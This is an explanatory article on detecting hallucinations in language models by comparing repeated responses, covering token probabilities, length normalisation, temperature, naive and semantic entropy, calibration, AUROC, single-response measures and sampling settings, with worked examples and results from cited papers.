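# Measuring inconsistency in generated text by comparing whole responses

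## Token probabilities, whole responses and kinds of inconsistency

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt, and its replies to the same prompt can vary. Sometimes only the wording changes, but sometimes the replies make conflicting claims, so they cannot all be right. Researchers treat this disagreement as a reason to distrust any one of the replies. To measure it, they generate several replies, decide which ones mean the same thing, calculate a score from those groupings and compare the score with known errors. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from probability, starting with the terms for how a model produces a sentence.

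### How a response gets its probability

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it, and the computation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is drawn about one time in five. The draws depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and a new seed can change the text from the first word onward.

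A response is one complete answer. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities:

P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(token L, given all earlier tokens)

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.36. No factor can exceed 1, so the product shrinks as the response grows. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. The longer response is thousands of times less probable, even though each of its tokens is as likely as those in the shorter one.

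The usual correction is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. *MARS* (2024) writes this in an equivalent form, as the product of the token probabilities, each raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. The ten-token and hundred-token responses above then both score 0.9.

A length-normalised score is not a probability, since the scores of all possible responses do not add up to 1. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) interpret length normalisation as assuming that the expected uncertainty of a response does not depend on its length. They use the method, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical support despite some success in practice.

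That claim holds for some tasks and fails for others. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, computed several uncertainty scores for the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Uncertainty from raw response probability rose with length, as expected. Two scores that average over tokens fell with length, although they are meant to correct for it. In translation, quality hardly varied with length, so both trends were artefacts. In mathematics, longer answers were wrong more often. *TokUR* (2025) reports a consistent result on three sets of mathematics problems, where normalisation made its own score worse at identifying wrong reasoning and answer length alone was a competitive signal. Vashurin and colleagues propose fitting a straight line of score against length and keeping only the part of the score that the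 line does not explain. Where quality itself changes with length, they add that part of the trend back, which requires a set of answers of known quality.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which is to use raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. The choice made little difference to its results on short questions about images.

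Neither version helps when the model is uncertain about only one word. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) points out that a sum or an average over tokens can hide one very uncertain token among many safe ones. For example, nine tokens in a ten-token sentence might have probability 0.99, while the tenth, which carries the answer, has 0.5. The length-normalised score is 0.92, which is high even though the model is very uncertain about the answer.

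### Temperature and entropy

Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. They stay the same at temperature 1, become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and become 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes repeated responses more varied. Because part of any disagreement comes from this setting, a figure for agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

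Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. The formula, H = −Σ p ln p, multiplies each outcome's probability by its natural logarithm, adds the products and changes the sign. With two possible answers at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and if one answer is certain it is zero.

The formula can be applied to a language model at two levels. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) distinguish the token level, meaning the spread over the next token, from the sequence level, meaning the spread over complete responses. Nobody can compute the sequence-level spread exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. They therefore estimate it from a limited number of responses and divide each response's log-probability by its length so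 that long and short outputs are comparable.

This kind of entropy treats each exact wording as a separate outcome, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two. Researchers call it naive entropy, while semantic entropy is calculated after grouping responses that have the same meaning.

### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is fluent generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. The word is now used for nearly every kind of model error, which Farquhar and colleagues consider unhelpful because different errors have different causes. They single out confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

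Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes gives the incorrect answer G12D, a different mutation at the same position in the protein. A user who gets the correct answer is lucky, because some other seed would have produced the wrong one in the same confident tone. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the work, suggests a practical test, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

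Many errors pass that test. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled responses all have the same meaning as that answer. If even one of the 15 differs in meaning, the paper calls the error inconsistent.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent or inconsistent therefore depends partly on the number of samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, about one in five sets of 15 samples will contain only that answer. The same error would count as self-consistent in those sets and inconsistent in the rest.

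### What "inconsistency" can refer to

Confabulation shows up as disagreement among independent responses, even if no single response contains anything odd. A tester gives the model the same prompt in ten separate conversations and compares the responses. Sampling agreement is the degree to which those responses match in content.

A response can also contradict itself, for instance by giving a person's birth year as 1950 in the first line and 1952 in the last. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) studies pairs of contradictory sentences within the same context. Two such sentences cannot both be true, so a tester who finds a pair can identify an error without consulting a reference work. The paper's method compares two sentences that the model generated for the same position in a text, so it is closer to repeated sampling than its definition of self-contradiction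 suggests.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, define semantic drift as movement away from the subject of the prompt, with relevance, coherence or truthfulness declining as the text goes on. They had Llama 2 70B write 500 short biographies and checked the individual facts. Correct facts tended to come first and false ones later, and in 37% of the biographies the shift from correct to false came within the first tenth of the facts. Six other models, including GPT-4, showed the same pattern. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't show how strongly current models drift. The term also refers to the gradual change in a text's meaning when it is repeatedly summarized, paraphrased or translated.

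These problems can occur separately. A biography can start to include invented details without ever contradicting itself. If a model repeats the same misconception in all ten responses, the responses agree perfectly.

Published terminology often doesn't distinguish between kinds of inconsistency. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), some authors use "self-consistency" for the ability to reason deductively without self-contradiction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same word for stable behaviour when a tester makes small edits to a multiple-choice question, for reasoning that supports its own conclusion, and for a coherent organisation of concepts. It also warns that a model can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. Interpreting a "consistency" score therefore requires knowing what the testers compared.

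### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, though many papers treat the two as the same. Uncertainty is the spread in what the model might produce, and no answer key shows how large that spread should be for a given question. Confidence is the model's belief that a particular answer is correct, which can be checked against an answer key. Some methods prompt the model to state its confidence in words or percentages, and the stated confidence is often too high.

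Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers 80% confidence each and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated on that set.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Liang and colleagues give the example of a score that never varies. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer has a confidence of 70%, the calibration is perfect, but the score can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Other scores rank right and wrong answers in nearly the ideal order, even though their values don't match any real frequency.

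### How to read an AUROC

To find errors, a tester needs to know how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
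| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Wrong answer A scores above all three right answers, and wrong answer C scores above D and E but below B. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1. If all five scores were equal, every pair would be a tie and count as half, giving an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. With so few answers, changing one score can change the result considerably. If B had scored 0.35 instead of 0.6, the AUROC would have been 1.

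In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, naive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.691 over 30 combinations of task and model. This means that in roughly seven out of ten pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, and Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers that test scores against correctness report only ranking measures like this one. The AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are. A model that is wrong once in a hundred answers and a model that is wrong half the time can have the same AUROC, although a high score is far more likely to indicate an error in the second model.

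Test results also depend on which answers count as wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations but scored it against all incorrect answers, including consistent errors that it cannot detect. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

### Black-box and white-box access

A tester's access to the model determines which of these quantities they can compute. A tester with black-box access sees only the text, while one with white-box access also sees the token probabilities and the internal states, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Liang and colleagues add a middle level, gray-box access, where the tester sees the probabilities but not the internal states.

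When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities, so they could not compute its naive entropy. They counted responses instead. If seven out of ten responses give G12C and three give G12D, the shares 0.7 and 0.3 take the place of probabilities, and the entropy is 0.61. Counting works with any model that can be queried repeatedly, but it requires several responses to every question. With access to a model's internal states, a tester can train a small classifier to predict errors from a single response, but the training needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

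## Why comparing responses can reveal errors that token probabilities miss

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce an exact wording, but whether a response is wrong depends on what it means. A tester who can see these probabilities and uses them instead of comparing responses can therefore be misled, as two invented examples show.

### Ten wordings of one fact

Suppose we ask a model which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics. It has ten possible replies, each with probability 0.1, including "Stockholm", "It was Stockholm" and "The 1912 Games took place in Stockholm". We also ask when the bridge in a small town opened, and the model has two possible replies, "1931" and "1934", each with probability 0.5.

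Naive entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), for the Olympics question and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the bridge question. By this measure, the Olympics question is more than three times as uncertain, although every reply to it is correct and at least half the replies to the bridge question are wrong.

Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning before applying the entropy formula. The ten Stockholm replies become one outcome with probability 1, so the entropy falls to 0. The two years can't both be right, so they stay separate outcomes and the entropy stays at 0.69.

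The two measures differ by an exact amount. Naive entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average spread of wordings within each meaning, as a third case makes clear:

| Possible replies | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | Spread of wordings within a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city, ten wordings | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Two years, one wording each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two years, five wordings each | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

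The top and bottom rows have the same naive entropy, but the replies conflict only in the bottom row.

Length normalisation doesn't reliably fix this. If every reply had five tokens, dividing by length would give 0.46 for the Olympics question and 0.14 for the bridge question, which is still the wrong order. If the Olympics replies had ten tokens each and the bridge replies two, the figures would be 0.23 and 0.35, which is the right order, but only because the lengths happen to differ.

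### One doubtful word in a fluent sentence

The bridge question can also mislead a tester who looks at a single response. Suppose the model gives the date in a 20-token sentence. The year is one token with probability 0.3, and the other 19 tokens have probability 0.95 each. The remaining probability at the year's position is on other years. A different prompt asks what the bridge looks like, and the model generates a 20-token description in which every token has probability 0.85. The alternatives here are all harmless, such as "large" instead of "big".

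| Measure | Sentence with the doubtful year | Harmless description |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Length-normalised score | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Share of repeated responses with the same meaning | 30% | 100% |

Both the product and the length-normalised score are higher for the sentence with the doubtful year, so it looks safer by either measure.

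The lowest token probability gives the right order here, but cases where it fails are easy to construct. If the description could equally well begin with "The", "This" or "It", its first token would have a probability of about 0.33, nearly as low as the year's. To see that the choice of first word changes nothing, the tester would need to know how each version continues, which repeated sampling shows.

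### Tests on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, giving 30 pairings of model and task. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic, and the models answered in one sentence. Some of the questions came with passages containing the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few errors when given them. For each question, they graded one response generated at temperature 0.1 and calculated the entropy from ten others generated at temperature 1.

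| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

The naive entropy in this test used length-normalised probabilities, unlike the plain version in the Olympics example. Semantic entropy correctly ordered about ten more pairs in every hundred than naive entropy did. The average share it ordered correctly stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

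To ask a model whether its main answer was true, the researchers gave it that answer, the sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, then recorded the probability it gave to "True". This method seemed to work better with larger models, so its result for 2023 models may understate how well it works now. The classifier, which used the model's final internal state, did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

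One of their examples closely resembles the Olympics case. When asked which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to, Llama 2 70B named the industrial sector in several different wordings. Naive entropy wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not. Semantic entropy was misleadingly high, however, for a question about the launch of a television service. Some responses gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998", and the grouping step treated these as different answers. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how well the grouping step identifies matching responses.

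### Why agreement should track correctness

These results don't explain why agreement is related to truth, since a model's responses can also agree on a wrong answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on how models learn.

A model's semantic confidence on a question is the share of its responses that fall in the largest group when they are grouped by meaning. If 35 out of 50 responses give the same answer, the semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

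The explanation applies first to base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Training adjusts such a model to reduce its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of the loss that depends on this confidence is:

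−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% and spread the difference over the other answers in proportion, the figure would be:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is miscalibrated in this sense if and only if some simple change to its confidence would reduce its loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds all the improvements that are easy for the model to learn, which has some theoretical support but no full proof. It also needs an account of when a change of confidence is easy to learn. To make "Stockholm" less likely as a final answer, the model must adjust the probabilities from the first token onward, so it needs to estimate how likely each final answer is before it generates anything. The authors prove that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment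 if such estimates were available throughout the response, but they do not prove that training would find it.

A model can be calibrated without knowing the correct answer, as long as it can estimate its own likely answers. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a perfectly calibrated model with 95% semantic confidence on each of 1,000 questions would still be wrong on 50 of them. Its responses to each of those 50 questions would agree almost completely.

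Researchers tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, a set of trivia questions and a set of factual questions chosen for their difficulty. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the researchers sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, either in a few words or in a full sentence. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they were often wrong. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy in these settings.

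### How tuning and step-by-step reasoning can break the link

Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions. Some of this training uses example answers and the same loss as before, so the theory still applies. Other methods reward responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, which creates a different incentive.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. A model that gives them 70% and 30% of the time will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours a model whose responses all agree, even though the answer they agree on still has a 30% chance of being wrong.

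The experiments fit this account. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because their responses agreed more often than their accuracy justified. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This comparison is more informative than the overall pattern because all three versions share the same starting model.

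Step-by-step reasoning causes a different problem. A model may have no good estimate of its final answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has worked through the steps, so the theory does not predict calibration. Base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the responses, so disagreement exaggerated the risk of error. When instruction-tuned models reasoned first, their responses also disagreed too much on school mathematics, but agreed too much on competition-level problems.

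The authors also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for base models of five sizes to predict the spread of final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the spread well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The result is a correlation on one set of school mathematics problems, but it supports the idea that early estimates matter.

Agreement between responses can rank answers by their risk of error even when it is poorly calibrated. When Farquhar and colleagues tested chat and instruction-tuned models, semantic entropy still separated right from wrong answers fairly well. But a tester needs a set of marked answers before treating 95% agreement as a 95% chance of being right.

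### What token probabilities contain

Token probabilities contain the information needed to measure agreement in meaning. In the Olympics example, a tester with the full list of possible replies and their probabilities could add the ten Stockholm probabilities to get 1 and calculate semantic entropy exactly, without sampling. Liang and colleagues state the general result that, once there is a rule for which wordings match, the probabilities of all the wordings determine the probabilities of all the meanings. The wording probabilities cannot be recovered from the meaning probabilities, because the same total for "Stockholm" could be divided among the ten wordings in many ways.

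One response follows only one path through the possible texts. With white-box access, a tester can see the probability of every alternative token at each step of that path, but not the sentence that would have followed it. If "Stockholm" and "It" are equally likely as the first token, the tester can't tell from the response that begins with "Stockholm" that the other would have named the same city. Sampling more responses explores some of these other paths.

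Liang and colleagues also measured how much information from a single response adds beyond what the samples already provide. They trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. One used only information about meaning, taken from the greedy answer and 20 sampled responses. Another also used the token probabilities along the greedy answer, and a third added the model's internal state after each layer.

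| Information available to the classifier | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.909 |
| Sampled meanings and token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| All of these and internal states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.912 |

TriviaQA and PopQA both consist of short factual questions. For the instruction-tuned model, token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.013 on TriviaQA and by less on PopQA. They lowered it slightly for the base model. Internal states helped more than token probabilities for the instruction-tuned model, especially on errors where it gave its answer a high probability.

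The researchers then isolated how much the wording varied among responses with the same meaning, shown in the last column of the Olympics table. This variation correlated only weakly with correctness, which supports removing it from the score. However, every classifier in the experiment had access to the sampled responses, so the results do not show how well a single response alone would have predicted correctness.

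### Single-response measures that match sampling

Several recent papers test single responses, and some find that this works about as well as sampling. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) starts from scoring rules, which are formulas for grading predicted probabilities against actual outcomes. A rule that gives each outcome a penalty of −ln p leads to entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and estimating entropy requires many responses. A simpler rule, based only on whether the outcome was the most probable one, leads to a measure that depends only on the probability of the most likely response.

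Finding the most likely response is impractical, so G-NLL uses the greedy response and calculates −ln P without length normalisation. The paper reports that G-NLL matches or exceeds sampling methods across a range of models and tasks. It would still fail on the Olympics example, where it gives the safe question a higher uncertainty score (−ln 0.1 = 2.30) than the risky one (−ln 0.5 = 0.69). Its success therefore depends on test questions whose answers do not vary much in wording.

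The comparison in *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) suggests that short factual questions often meet that condition. Gabriel and Wang used only the first content-bearing token of the greedy answer, skipping punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They calculated the entropy over the 100 most probable tokens at that position and rescaled it to a confidence between 0 and 1. If the model is choosing between two people, for example, the choice often appears in the first part of the name.

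Researchers tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning between the greedy answer and ten sampled responses. The advantage of first-token confidence was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the researchers describe the methods as matching. Using both together raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, so the samples contained some extra information.

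In their results, agreement based on identical text, after minor clean-up, had a mean AUROC of 0.791, almost the same as agreement in meaning. These answers varied so little in wording that grouping them by meaning could hardly help. In the Olympics example, the first tokens would include "Stockholm", "It" and "The", so first-token confidence would probably be low even though the responses agree completely in content.

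In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) address the problem of the doubtful year with a score that combines a response's average token entropy with its highest. They collect token entropies from other responses as a reference, then find the share of these values that each figure equals or exceeds. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. If the average exceeds 60% of the reference values and the maximum exceeds 95%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. In the sentence about the bridge, the year would raise the maximum even though it barely affects the average.

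Across 80 pairings of model and question set, this score did not differ significantly from semantic entropy and had the higher AUROC in 72% of pairings. The researchers calculated the reference values and the AUROC from the same responses, which may make the score look better than it would on new questions. That concern doesn't apply to perplexity, an older measure equal to 1 divided by the length-normalised score. Perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight question sets for GPT-4o mini and on five of the eight for Llama 3 8B.

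These results conflict with the clear advantage that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy. Ties may be part of the reason. If all the sampled responses to a question agree, its semantic entropy is 0, so it ties with every other question whose responses all agree. The token probabilities of those answers still differ, so a measure based on them can put the questions in some order. Ties would matter most for models that rarely vary their answers.

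Sampling still outperformed single-response measures in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026). Semantic entropy scored 71.9% on Llama 7B and 72.1% on Llama 13B, while the better of two single-response entropy measures scored 67.8% and 70.1%. The paper's own method scored highest, as is common when researchers test a new method against existing ones.

The method for marking answers as right or wrong can also change which uncertainty measure performs best. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 measures under different marking methods, including word overlap with a reference answer and verdicts from other language models. When they averaged the results over several model judges, length-normalised semantic entropy was among the best three measures in 56%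 of cases, G-NLL in 38%, and semantic entropy without length normalisation in 13%. Answer length, which is not designed to measure uncertainty, was among the best three in 31%.

When the researchers instead chose the most favourable marking method for each measure, G-NLL rose to 69% and length-normalised semantic entropy to 67%. The group includes all three researchers who proposed G-NLL, so its lower result under averaged judges is unlikely to reflect a bias against it. The group also found that the AUROC from a single judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04. The difference of 0.027 between first-token confidence and agreement in meaning came from a single judge and is smaller than that, although changing the judge might move both scores in the same direction.

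For short factual answers, a tester who can see token probabilities should check a single-response measure before assuming that sampling will do better. Gabriel and Wang recommend reporting first-token confidence as a baseline for the same reason. Their experiments, like those of Villani and colleagues, covered only short answers, and both papers leave long text as an open question. A paragraph can contain dozens of facts, and neither first-token confidence nor average token entropy can identify which of them are wrong.

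## Drawing the repeated responses

How much sampled responses agree depends partly on how the tester draws them. Drawing the responses is the first step of the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy. Mistakes in sampling carry over into the grouping and the score, where they are harder to notice.

### The procedure and a running example

For questions with short answers, a tester can use the settings of Farquhar and colleagues:

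1. Write the prompt and include an instruction about length. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence.
2. Generate one response at temperature 0.1. This is the answer to be judged.
3. Generate ten more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50 (both explained below). Start a new conversation and use a new random seed each time.
4. Save the text of all eleven responses, the token probabilities if the service provides them, the exact model version and every setting.

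The low-temperature response serves as the model's best answer, and the other ten show what else it might have answered. Later work uses similar settings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods using five responses at temperature 1, or a single response at temperature 0.1 for methods that don't need repeated sampling.

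Suppose a tester asks, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" and gets the ten responses below. They are invented, and sorted here by content.

| No. | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C. |
| 2 | The target is KRAS G12C. |
| 3 | It inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS. |
| 4 | It is KRAS G12C. |
| 5 | Sotorasib acts on KRAS with the G12C mutation. |
| 6 | The drug binds to the KRAS G12C protein. |
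| 7 | Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D. |
| 8 | The target is KRAS G12D. |
| 9 | It inhibits the G12D mutant of KRAS. |
| 10 | Sotorasib targets a mutant form of KRAS. |

The answer to be judged, generated separately at temperature 0.1, is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C." Six of the ten responses give the same mutation, three give a different one, and the last is true but doesn't specify a mutation.

### What to vary

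The tester in this example changed only the random seed. Changing the prompt or the model exposes other kinds of instability.

| What changes | What stays the same | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Prompt and model | The model's probability is spread over several answers |
| Wording of the prompt | Model and intended question | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| Model | Prompt | The answer depends on which model produced it |

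Liang and colleagues also include methods that resample a single model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. This is rarely practical for large models because they have billions of parameters, which are often inaccessible.

Changing only the seed is the natural test for confabulation, but it reveals little when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is younger. The model answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so repeated sampling would mostly have returned the same error. When they paraphrased the question four ways, two versions produced "Yes" and two "No".

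SPUQ makes such changes systematically. It can paraphrase the prompt, add meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, replace the general instructions that precede the question, or change the temperature. It then measures how closely the other responses match the original one, giving more weight to prompts that resemble the original. In tests on five models and four sets of questions, SPUQ reduced calibration error by about half on average compared with existing methods. Part of the gain may come simply from lower confidence scores, since the models were overconfident.

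Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, show the same effect with the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" Their model repeatedly answered no, usually with the explanation that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked whether 3691 had any factors besides itself and one, or used other equivalent wordings, the model's answers correctly treated the number as prime. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.994 on 500 such questions. However, every number in that set was prime, so a model that tended to confirm any reworded question would also have done well. On two sets of open-ended questions, the AUROC was 0.880 and 0.772, or 0.138 and 0.067 higher than for repeated sampling of the original prompt.

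A paraphrase can also change the question. One of SPUQ's versions asks whether it is "possible" that Jay-Z will turn 60 first, a weaker claim than the original. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues ask a language model whether each new wording is equivalent to the original, and discard those it judges different. They also sample several responses to each wording. If the responses agree within each wording but differ between wordings, the phrasing probably caused the difference. With only one response per wording, a tester can't tell the effect of the phrasing from that of the seed.

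SAC3 also puts the questions to another model, which can expose errors that the original model repeats under every wording.

### Choosing the temperature

Farquhar and colleagues report that their method is not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but extreme temperatures still distort the results. Suppose the choice between G12C and G12D depends on one token, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The formula for temperature gives the following figures:

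| Temperature | Probability of G12D | Chance that ten responses all say G12C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 40% | less than 1% |

At temperature 0.1, ten responses would almost always agree, even though the model gives a different answer 30% of the time at temperature 1. This setting is suitable for generating the answer to be judged, but not for measuring how stable that answer is.

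High temperatures can make responses disagree even when the model's usual answer is correct. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly answered a question about a US senator at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so a tester relying on agreement would have rejected the correct answer.

Gao and colleagues found that raising the temperature above 0.7 tended to improve calibration. When they tuned their method for GPT-4 on five small sets of questions, a temperature of 1 worked best on three sets and 2 worked best on the other two. The settings with temperature 1 had the lower calibration error on the test questions. This supports starting with 1, although the best value may differ for other models and tasks.

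### Top-p and top-k

Top-p and top-k sampling exclude improbable tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, such as 50. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) describes the steps. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The top two add up to only 0.85, so the program keeps the top three, rescales their probabilities to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and draws one.

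These limits matter most at high temperatures. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 95% and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 5% equally. A temperature of 2 lowers the sensible token's probability to 12%, because it raises all the small probabilities at once. With top-k set to 50 at the same temperature, only 49 unsuitable tokens remain and the sensible token has a probability of 74%.

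Truncation can also hide real disagreement. If "C" has a probability of 0.92 and "D" has 0.08 at the decisive position, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "C", so "D" never appears, however many responses are drawn. Without truncation, ten responses would include at least one "D" about 57% of the time. A tester who wants to detect rare wrong answers should use a higher top-p or turn truncation off.

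Reports often give the temperature but not the other limits on sampling. Wang and Zhang left all other sampling settings at each model's default, so temperature 1 may not have had the same effect on all four of their models.

### How many responses to draw

Drawing more responses gives a better picture of the possible answers. An answer with a 10% chance of appearing is missing from 59% of sets of five responses and 35% of sets of ten. Small sets can also misrepresent how often common answers occur. Karimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that names Sydney as Australia's capital with probability 70% and Canberra with 30%, yet gives Sydney in nine of ten responses. Sydney would appear at least nine times in about 15% of such sets.

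Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of extra responses levelled off at around five, while Farquhar and colleagues chose ten after comparing different numbers. Small samples bias the entropy estimate, but every extra response takes more compute.

### Searching for different meanings

Ordinary sampling finds alternative answers only by chance, and many of the responses may repeat the same point. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that searches for alternatives directly. It starts with one response and estimates which tokens matter most to the meaning, using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced"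 changes little, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim.

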